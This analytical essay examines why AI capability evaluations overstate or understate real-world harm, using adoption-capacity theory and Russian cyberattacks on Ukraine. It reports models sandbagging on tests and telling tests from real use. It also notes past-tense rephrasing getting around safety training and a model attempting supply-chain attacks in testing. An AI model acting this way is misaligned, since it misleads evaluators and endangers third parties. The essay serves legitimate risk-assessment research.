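# Why demonstrated capability often fails to become operational effect, and what that means for AI uplift evaluations

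## What capability evaluations measure and what an attack needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. The results inform decisions about who may use a model, with which safeguards, and how tightly the developer guards it against theft.

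A high score on a capability evaluation establishes a capability, but an attack also requires people, organization, materials, a target worth attacking and defenders who fail to stop it. To interpret the score, we need to know why demonstrated capability often fails to become operational effect (a real-world change that serves the attacker's purpose) and which obstacles AI could remove. A high score should raise an estimate of harm only slightly if AI leaves the main obstacles in place, but it is a serious warning if AI removes them.

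### Kinds of evaluation

The cheapest capability evaluation to run is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score at the end. On one such benchmark, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and working with others and is hard to write down, so the result is more worrying than a high mark in a textbook exam would be. But the benchmark tests only text answers to ready-made problems. Nobody in the test handled a virus, and a novice in a laboratory must first notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it.

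Other evaluations have the model act as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools toward a goal, with little or no human direction between steps. Testers can let an agent attack a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, was the hardest range that the UK government's AI Security Institute had built by December 2026. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

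Uplift is how much better a person or group performs with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. An uplift study measures it by comparing people with and without access to the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers recruit non-specialists, have groups with and without the model draw up attack plans, and ask specialists to grade the plans. The uplift counts as "material" if the difference between the groups is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Law and treaties limit how close to a real weapon such a study can come, so researchers often use harmless stand-ins such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Results in biology have ranged from no clear effect to substantial help.

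Uplift studies come closest to the situation that worries developers, but they are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large study can take months while models advance week to week, and proposes forecasting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift in one harmful capability, and each BM is a score on a public benchmark. Each β, fitted on studies of older models, gives how much uplift changes with the corresponding score. The forecast depends on the assumption that this relation still holds for the new model. Fitting it also requires several past uplift studies, and comprehensive ones are rare.

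### Thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide how to act on evaluation results. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, the company tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents with such commitments in 2025.

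*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for CBRN weapons: expert-level instruction that "would enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. A comparison of written attack plans doesn't test production or deployment, so a developer who relies on one has to infer from the plans whether a non-expert could do either.

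OpenAI's framework has two levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and put all agentic use of the model, including in training, under monitoring.

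OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber threshold, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The release came with stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

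OpenAI acted in August because it could not exclude the capability. Anthropic had done much the same in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Precautions like these are not forecasts of attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards at each successive threshold. Developers often leave out a safety margin for errors in the tests.

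### From a capability to harm

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a capability threshold measures neither. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results alone cannot express risk, because they are about what a model can do. Several steps lie between a model having a capability and harm occurring.

An attacker must first want to cause harm enough to accept the expense and the risk of arrest. The attacker must then choose a target whose loss would serve their purpose and get access, which means a foothold in a network or, for a biological weapon, the strain, the equipment and a place to work. Execution may take weeks and require several people who can keep a secret and correct each other's mistakes. It also depends heavily on money and organization, which are the basis of what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, an actor's ability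 to put an innovation to use. Successful execution produces a technical effect, such as a set of encrypted files or a live culture of the pathogen. The attacker still has to make use of that effect by collecting the ransom or spreading the pathogen among people.

Ziosi and colleagues sketch how AI could increase the harm from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In their scenario, a moderately resourced group targets small and medium-sized firms, using AI to harvest e-mail addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Its attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. AI helps with several steps of the attack, but it doesn't help the attacker when a firm restores its files from a backup and declines to pay.

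The effects of an attack also differ in kind, and can be technical, operational or strategic. Suppose a state plants a wiper, malicious software that deletes data to disable computers, in the computer network of an enemy's railway just before an offensive. If the wiper disables two thousand computers, that is a technical effect. If dispatchers then cannot move trains and reinforcements reach the front two days late, that is an operational effect. A strategic effect would be a change in the course of the war, such as the fall of a city that the reinforcements would have held. A technical effect can occur without an operational one, and an operational effect without a strategic one, since dispatchers may run the trains by telephone and the reinforcements' delay may not matter.

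### How a test can mislead

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for their finding that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Many benchmarks don't measure the skill they are meant to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, or because the test questions were in its training data. Models with similar scores can also behave differently. When researchers tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every use, and rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has sometimes got around safety training.

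A model's accuracy alone also doesn't reliably predict how well a person does with its help. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI on complex tasks, while software developers believed that it was making them more productive. The figure is dated, because their review covers evidence from before December 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The problem for evaluations remains, because people can think AI is helping them when it is hindering them.

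An evaluation can overpredict harm when success in the test doesn't carry over to the real task. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 100% score was a poor guide to how well the model would exploit new flaws, though 39% is still concerning.

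The Zero Energy result also needs careful interpretation. As Thesis9 notes, no security team was watching the simulated network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model averaged 100% success on network-attack challenges but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems.

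Even success at the real task may not produce harm. An intruder can get into a company's network and find nothing worth stealing, or set off a wiper, after which the company may rebuild its machines over a weekend. Criminals were already using AI to write malicious code when data theft and ransomware rose between 2024 and 2025, but Bengio and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the rise appeared limited and probably secondary to other factors. This cautious judgment rests largely on incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely let anyone separate AI's contribution from other causes.

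The two errors have different remedies. To make results more likely to carry over to real conditions, testers can put live defenders on the cyber range, use fresh vulnerabilities, or have participants do bench work instead of writing plans. No test of the model, however realistic, will show whether a successful break-in would have hurt anybody, because that depends on the attackers, targets and defenders. Information about them has to come from the record of real attacks and weapons programs, and combining it with a test score to estimate harm is a separate calculation.

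Tests also underestimate a model when a skilled or persistent user gets more out of it than the testers did. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Outside parties have reportedly added supporting software to some models and reached greater cyber capabilities than pre-deployment tests had found. An automated run that stalls on a trivial obstacle also counts as a failure, even though a competent hacker would quickly clear the obstacle and let the model continue.

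Repeated attempts can make success likely even when a model usually fails. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who can practise offline on a copy of the target's software gets something like this benefit. An attacker working on a live network may not, because failed attempts can alert the defenders, and attempts that fail for the same reason are not independent.

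A model may also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its capabilities on a test. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Test results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the much harder Zero Energy.

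These errors may not cancel out. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because the tests generally cover one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several.

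## Adoption-capacity theory: money, organization and the use of new weapons

Political scientists have long asked why some armed forces use a new weapon well while others own it and gain little. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that an actor needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. His adoption-capacity theory uses these two requirements to predict how fast an innovation will spread and who will gain from it. He uses "innovation" to mean a new way of fighting, which includes both the weapon and the organization behind it.

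### How Horowitz measures the requirements

Financial intensity is what an innovation costs to acquire and use. The price per unit matters most, but Horowitz also rates a technology as less financially intensive if it has civilian uses.

Organizational capital is an organization's ability to change its recruitment, training, structure and methods. Nobody can observe it directly, so Horowitz uses three indicators, described in the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. The first is experimentation, the resources an armed force commits to trying disruptive methods, which he judges from budgets. The second is critical task focus, or how narrowly an organization defines its job, which he judges from internal documents. The US Army in Vietnam, for example, saw its job as applying overwhelming firepower, which made counterinsurgency hard to learn. The third is organizational age,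 which for a state's military is the time since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. As an organization ages, more of its members owe their rank to the existing methods and have the power to block new ones.

Horowitz judges how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first actor to use it. Others should succeed in adopting it if they have more money and organizational capital than it requires. Those that fall short can look for a countermeasure, ally with a state that has it, or stay out of the competition.

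Each requirement can be low or high, giving four combinations. The table follows Lin-Greenberg in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a 2024 lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Cost | Organizational change | Expected spread | Expected effect on power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small; the first user's lead is short | Chemical warfare |
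| High | Low | Medium | Favors existing powers; fairly short lead | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers; longer lead | Suicide bombing, blitzkrieg |
| High | High | Slow | Large and lasting; long lead | Aircraft carriers |

Horowitz's book has detailed cases for three of these rows, plus the battleship, which is a middling case on both money and organization. It has none for the top row, which covers weapons that are cheap and easy to absorb. This is unfortunate because people fear AI will be both for attackers.

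### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

Carrier warfare is expensive and requires a navy to reorganize itself, so Horowitz expected it to spread slowly. Britain's Royal Navy had the first carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships and used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Horowitz (2018) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. Most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which are cheaper ways to threaten carriers.

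This fits the prediction, though partly because Horowitz defines adoption strictly. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that he seems to count a navy as an adopter only if it has a supercarrier and its full escort group, which excludes France's *Charles de Gaulle*. A graded measure would show France as a near-success, though few navies would come close even by that measure.

Horowitz expected money to be the main barrier to adopting nuclear weapons. Even a crude bomb is so powerful that a state can benefit from it without rebuilding its army around it. The cost includes scientists and factories, because financial intensity covers all the resources a state has to mobilize. This cost should fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, and a government can also spread its spending over many years. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The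 Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that falling costs have allowed new states to acquire nuclear weapons, while many others that could have built a bomb chose American protection instead.

North Korea is hard for the theory to explain because it is very poor but has nuclear weapons. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies takes this as evidence that a state which badly wants a weapon will find the means. Horowitz claimed only that an explanation without capacity is incomplete, not that capacity explains everything. But a theory of who can adopt a weapon doesn't tell us who will try, which matters just as much for terrorism and crime.

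### Suicide bombing

Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) gives a much-cited figure of about $150 for the bomb used in a suicide attack, which almost any armed group can afford. The organizational demands are much heavier, because a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently from fighters who are meant to escape, and keep replacing them. Horowitz therefore expected young groups to adopt the tactic more readily than old ones with settled habits. The Basque group ETA never adopted it. The Provisional IRA forced drivers to carry car bombs by threatening their families, but did not send its own members. The Palestinian group Fatah adopted the tactic only in the Second Intifada, well after its younger rival Hamas.

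Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and willing members, but lacked the tacit knowledge it needed. It got that knowledge before the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa, when Osama bin Laden sent commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had bombed the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983.

Horowitz also tested the theory statistically on 233 terrorist groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. He used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a group adopts the tactic. His fullest model has the form

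log-odds of adoption = a − 0.010 × age + 3.225 × R − 0.095 × age × R + controls

Here a is a constant, age is in years, and R is 1 for a religiously motivated group and 0 for any other. The controls include a group's other motives, its region and any link to al-Qaeda. Each additional year of age changes a religious group's log-odds of adoption by −0.010 − 0.095 = −0.105, which cuts the odds by about 10%. The estimated probability of adoption is 50–60% in a religious group's first five years, 27% by year fifteen and 15% by year twenty-two. For other groups, the probability never exceeds 7.5% in the first five years, and age has no statistically significant effect.

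Age therefore mattered only among religious groups. Horowitz argues that religious networks spread the know-how between groups, so a young group outside them was flexible enough to adopt but had nobody to learn from. Almost all the religious groups in his data were Islamic, and he calls this part of the evidence suggestive.

### The Gillis' objections

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). They concluded that the case does not support the theory once the problems in the research design are corrected. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

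Their most damaging criticism is that Horowitz calculated every group's age as of 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year is counted as 23 years old, though it never had time to grow rigid. The variable therefore measures when a group was founded. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and some may have intended to use the tactic from the start.

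They also argue that size is a better sign of rigidity than age, because the business research behind the theory dealt largely with big firms. When they measured rigidity by size, size either made no difference or made adoption more likely, whereas rigidity should make adoption less likely.

Finally, Horowitz assumed that all groups had an interest in suicide bombing, so any group that didn't use it appears to have been unable to. The Gillis think many groups had no need of it. They argue that groups turn to suicide bombing when the enemy is too well protected for ordinary attacks, and they measured protection by the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. When they included that measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

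Horowitz answered some of these criticisms. He argued that the Gillis' size categories are crude, putting groups of 100 and 1,000 members together, and that armored vehicles, for which the data end in 2001, are a poor guide to how well a country guards its police stations. He also defended the founding date, arguing that what matters is whether a group formed before or after the tactic appeared in the early 1980s. The Gillis replied that later groups had also seen many more suicide attacks to imitate, so the date can't separate the effect of flexibility from that of exposure.

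The Gillis have the stronger argument on this last point, and the regression is weak evidence that old organizations are too rigid to adopt. The history of al-Qaeda and Hezbollah doesn't depend on the regression, but it supports only the narrower claim that groups needed to learn from experienced people. The Gillis still accept the wider theory that organizational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, and they found such obstacles in their own work on drones.

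Another criticism is that the theory risks circularity. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, organizational capital is so loosely defined that one could infer it from success and then use it to explain that success, and an old organization may have survived because it adapts well. Horowitz guards against circularity by measuring organizational capital before the innovation appears. This is feasible for a navy with published budgets but much harder for a secret organization.

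### Criminals and small groups

In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview on an American think tank's blog, Horowitz said that a group's age and use of suicide bombing can be observed, but its internal workings often can't. He also writes in his article that evidence of experimentation by terrorist groups is mostly anecdotal. Two of his three indicators are therefore largely unavailable for the actors that matter most in AI misuse.

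His statistical test also left out any group that attacked only once or killed nobody, with good reason, because many such groups barely existed. But this excludes lone attackers and cells that form for a single operation, and the data never included criminals who work for profit. His numbers therefore can't be used to estimate what AI does for a novice.

The theory also concerns an organization's ability to change, which differs from its ability to carry out a large task. A group of three people has no senior officers to overrule and can change its methods quickly, but it may be unable to staff a laboratory or run several intrusions at once. Research that Horowitz cites found that larger terrorist groups are deadlier, because they can draw on more experience. A small group may therefore adopt a new tool quickly but gain little from it.

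### AI as an enabling technology

Horowitz's 2018 article treats AI as an enabling technology with many uses, like electricity or the combustion engine, so the theory applies to each use separately. Software that sorts drone footage lets a military do an existing job faster and threatens nobody's career. Replacing a few expensive fighter jets with swarms of cheap drones would change who gets promoted and who commands, so Horowitz expected an air force run by fighter pilots to resist it.

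How fast military AI spreads would depend on where it comes from. If military uses stay close to commercial ones, Horowitz expected many countries to catch up quickly and the first user's lead to be short. If the important uses need secret military research, or computing power that only the richest countries can afford, the leaders would keep their advantage longer. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of hardware, but running it takes far less. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz judged that the general-purpose uses would be more common.

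He was writing about narrow systems that each did one task. Current models can write code, troubleshoot laboratory protocols and attack networks, so someone who has one for office work already has much of what an attacker would otherwise need to acquire separately. This strengthens the case for fast spread, except where developers' safeguards hold.

In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes a military over decades, through many separate applications and higher industrial output. Buying one electric generator, for example, doesn't electrify an army. In their view, the advantage goes to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, because that industry has the engineers and makes most of the improvements. They therefore dispute the idea that general-purpose technologies narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries.

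As evidence, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia around the First World War. Britain had a strong electrical industry and used radio and electrical fire control effectively, while Russia relied on foreign suppliers for critical components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers, the Russian army had so little signal equipment and expertise that the Germans could learn its marching orders. Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which don't depend on a broad industrial base. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarine warfare. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916–17.

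The comparison is well designed, but it covers only one technology and two countries. Some of its evidence also supports Horowitz's theory. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to when applied to misuse. Ding and Dafoe ask when a technology transforms an entire military, whereas an attacker may need only one application to work. Russia's electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, though sixty years later Russia still couldn't electrify its army. Someone who uses a commercial AI model also relies on the developer's industrial base, so they don't need one at home. The long delays that Ding and Dafoe expect for armies therefore give little reason to expect similar delays for criminals.

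### Ukraine's military adoption of AI

Ukraine has been adopting military AI during a war for survival, with the support of a large civilian software industry. The CSIS think-tank study *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that, around 2024, AI was still mostly experimental and served in supporting roles such as analyzing intelligence. Soldiers were not yet using it in fully autonomous modes on the battlefield.

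Ordinary software laid the groundwork for Ukraine's military AI. Between 2014 and 2022, volunteers from the technology sector built 11 systems for battlefield awareness and management. One, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and scouts. The military had an official rival, Dzvin, but bureaucracy and corruption held it back, and officers told CSIS that it had become irrelevant. Another volunteer program, Kropyva, passes target coordinates to the nearest artillery battery and calculates the aim. About 90–95% of Ukrainian artillery units adopted it, and it routinely cut the time between an order and a strike, by as much as a factor of ten. Once such systems had digitized the army's information, developers had data to train AI on.

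CSIS credits Ukraine's speed after 2022 to the urgency of the war, a strong private sector, the government's refusal to regulate military AI, and foreign technology such as Starlink's satellite links. Engineers also worked in repair vans and workshops near the front, where they could see their systems fail and fix them. But Ukraine had no long-term strategy for military AI, and its government bodies had limited management capacity. Computing power and research money were short, many volunteer teams depended on donations, and some engineers had fled the country.

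In *From Ukraine's Wartime Adaptation to Europe's Defence Readiness*, Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad (2026) trace the change to the crisis of 2014–15, when Russia seized Crimea and parts of eastern Ukraine, and Ukraine's mobilization and command systems stalled or broke up. They argue that the state had lacked ways to use the help society offered. It developed them over the following years by bringing companies, volunteers and local authorities into defense work.

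All of this is consistent with Horowitz. By his measure, Ukraine's military was arguably young in 2022, because the country had gone through a change of government and a serious defeat eight years earlier. Dzvin also failed where Delta succeeded, although Ukraine had the technical skill for both, which suggests that organization mattered more than skill. But Ding and Dafoe would equally have expected a country with more than 300,000 software and information technology specialists to do well, and the Gillis could point to the strong incentive. Ukraine had all three advantages, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. A force with plenty of skill but settled habits, such as Russia's cyber units, is a harder test.

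Ukraine's lead has also been short-lived. Executives told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation but now sometimes need two or three days.

### What the theory predicts for attackers who use AI

To apply the theory to misuse, we have to count the money and reorganization that the whole attack requires. The quickest break-in to the Zero Energy test network cost about $50, less than a suicide bomb. The bomb's price was a poor guide to which groups would use it, because most of the burden was recruitment and training. The price of a model run could be a poor guide too if an attacker still has to find accomplices, choose victims and launder the proceeds.

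Adopting the same model can therefore take more money and organizational change for some attackers than for others. An extortion gang that already sends fraudulent e-mails can have AI write them without changing its staff or how it divides the work. A gang that wants AI agents to break into dozens of companies at once faces a larger change, because it must also work out how to supervise the agents and negotiate with many victims. For a small group that wants a biological weapon, the model may be the cheapest part of the project. The group still needs a laboratory, the strain and people with practical skill, unless AI can replace some of that organization.

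Where AI is cheap and requires little reorganization, we should expect many attackers to adopt it within months, including newcomers who could not have attacked without it. In Horowitz's framework, such an innovation is minor because rivals soon have it too and the balance of power hardly changes. But the balance of power is the wrong measure for crime and terrorism, where a larger number of capable attackers is itself the harm. Defenders can buy the same models, but a hospital or utility with fixed procedures may take longer to change its methods than a new gang does, which gives the newcomers an advantage in the meantime.

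Where using AI requires a lot of reorganization, adoption should be slower and more uneven. A few flexible groups would adopt it first, and others would learn from them through direct contact, much as al-Qaeda learned from Hezbollah. If the main barrier is money, states and the richest criminal groups should benefit first. Records of real attacks can help distinguish these patterns by showing how quickly a technique spreads and whether its users are beginners or established groups.

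## Russian cyber sabotage in Ukraine before the invasion, 2015–2017

Sandworm, a hacking group that researchers and Western governments link to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 it released NotPetya, a wiper that spread around the world. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) uses Ukraine to test what hacking can achieve because conditions there favored the attackers. Sandworm was among the most skilled groups in the world, Russia and Ukraine were close in language and culture, and many Ukrainian industrial plants used Russian technology. If technical capability easily produced operational effects, it should have done so there.

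### The December 2015 power cut

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw their cursors move on their own and disconnect substations. Within about half an hour, intruders had done much the same at two other regional companies. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) and CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff. Maschmeyer writes of 230,000 people, but a customer is usually a household or business, so the number of people was probably higher.

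Preparing the blackout took between nine and 19 months, depending on the starting point. Maschmeyer counts from May 2014, when one of the companies received a phishing e-mail. But that e-mail was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration, so the attackers may not have been planning a blackout yet. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing center, begins its timeline in March 2015.

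The attackers spent much of this time studying their victims. They stole employees' passwords and used them to get from the office network to the computers that control substations. Each company ran different control software, so the attackers had to learn three systems. They also wrote faulty software for the devices that relay commands to the substations, and probably tested it on their own equipment. SANS and E-ISAC considered this long reconnaissance a greater strength than any of the group's tools.

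On the day of the attack, several attackers opened the circuit breakers remotely, using the companies' own controls. Malware had probably helped them get in, and it slowed the repairs, but it did not cause the outage. They also wiped computers, disabled the relay devices, cut backup power and flooded a call center with thousands of calls.

The companies sent engineers to the substations to restore power by hand, which took up to six hours. Maschmeyer notes that this was possible because the Soviet-era equipment still had manual controls. More than two months later, the technical damage still prevented the companies from operating the breakers remotely.

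The attackers were also lucky. According to Maschmeyer, all the affected companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier, and none had acted on it.

Russia gained very little from the attack. The lost electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's consumption for the day, and the few Ukrainian news outlets that covered the attack kept it off their front pages. Maschmeyer found no connection between the attack and Russia's military or diplomatic moves at the time. Russia had made its large gains in Crimea and the Donbas the year before, using troops and local proxies, and he found no sign that hacking had contributed to them.

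### The December 2016 power cut in Kyiv

Just before midnight on December 17, 2016, a substation near Kyiv lost power. The head of the national grid company put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

Estimates of how many people this affected vary widely. Tucker (2016), in *Ukrainian Power Company "99% Certain" Blackout Result of Cyber Attack*, reported 100,000 to 200,000 people, whereas Maschmeyer writes that the lost power could have supplied around 600,000 households. He calculated this by taking an American rule of thumb of 750 households per megawatt and multiplying it by four, because Ukrainians use about a quarter as much electricity per head. The figure in megawatts is more reliable than either estimate.

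This time software did the switching. The malware, which the security companies ESET and Dragos named Industroyer and CRASHOVERRIDE respectively, could send commands to grid equipment at a preset time with nobody at a keyboard. It was the first publicly known malware built to disrupt a power grid. The break-in that delivered it was much less novel. Slowik (2018) writes in *Anatomy of an attack* that even a junior penetration tester, someone paid to find holes in a client's network, would recognize the methods.

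Slowik also reconstructed the timeline from logs. The attackers may have sent their first phishing e-mails in January 2016, and they were in the office network by October at the latest. They entered the control network on December 1 and caused the blackout only 17 days later.

The attackers probably meant the blackout to lead to physical damage. In a later analysis, Dragos concluded that they also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. With the relays off, restoring the power might have destroyed machinery. Maschmeyer explains that this attempt failed because the attackers overlooked how the equipment read network addresses and sent their commands to the wrong ones.

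The grid company's staff switched to manual control and began restoring power after 30 minutes. They finished within an hour and a quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016).

Maschmeyer judges the effect smaller than in 2015, and again finds no strategic gain, since most people were asleep and most businesses closed. However, the second blackout probably cut off more energy than the first, though both amounts were tiny for a country. The second cut 200 megawatts for 30 to 75 minutes, or between 100 and 250 megawatt-hours, while the first cut 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption, or roughly 60 megawatt-hours.

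Russia may have had a goal other than a long blackout, such as testing its new malware. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes the malware as a framework that attackers could adapt to other countries' grids. Maschmeyer rejects the idea that the attack was a test, arguing that nobody would spend years on a mere test and that Sandworm had not used the tools again. The second reason no longer holds, because Sandworm tried an updated version on a Ukrainian energy company in 2022. The 2016 attack may therefore have been partly preparation for later attacks, though it served that purpose poorly if it taught Ukraine's engineers to recover faster.

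### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer explains these disappointing results by treating hacking as a form of subversion. Like a spy who takes a job in an enemy's factory, a hacker turns the victim's own systems against the victim, which works only while nobody notices. This is cheaper and less risky than using force, but he argues that the need for secrecy limits three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
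- Intensity combines how badly the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the victim's system and the effects produced through it.

Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because improving speed, intensity or control tends to make the other two worse. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the target works and makes mistakes or gets caught. Greater intensity requires access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which gives more people a chance to notice. An attacker who wants precise control has to study the target for longer and keep the attack from spreading. Maschmeyer's example of a patient operation is Stuxnet, malware that took about five years to develop and sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Even Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it.

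Sandworm spent many months preparing the 2015 attack to achieve an intense effect, but still lacked enough control to keep the power off. In 2016 it aimed for physical damage, which required deeper knowledge of the equipment, and a single misunderstanding about addresses made the attempt fail. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for the 2016 attack and concludes that greater intensity reduced both the group's speed and its control.

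Maschmeyer's figure of 31 months for the second attack is questionable because it includes all 19 months he had already counted for the first. By Slowik's dates, the second intrusion took at most about a year. That would make it faster than the first, even though it was more ambitious, which is the opposite of what the trilemma predicts. Maschmeyer can fairly reply that the group was building on what it had learned since 2014. But then the trade-off holds only at a given level of skill, and an attacker who becomes more skilled can improve speed, intensity and control at once.

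The trilemma also doesn't fully explain how quickly power was restored. More preparation would not have given Sandworm control of a switch that an engineer could work by hand. The victims' ability to operate without their computers limited the effect, and would also have limited what a faster or more careful attacker could do.

### NotPetya as a counterexample

Sandworm prepared NotPetya in about six months by adapting existing malware. It broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine. At least one of the company's servers had not been updated since 2013. Sandworm hid the wiper in an update that went out to customers on June 22, 2017, and activated it on June 27. The wiper then copied itself from machine to machine and scrambled the data on each one. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was pointless because no key existed to recover the data.

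With NotPetya, the attackers no longer had to break into each victim's network or operate its computers, as they had done at the power companies. According to Maschmeyer, NotPetya disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reached organizations in 65 countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The 500,000 figure is one anonymous specialist's extrapolation from the large firms he had helped.

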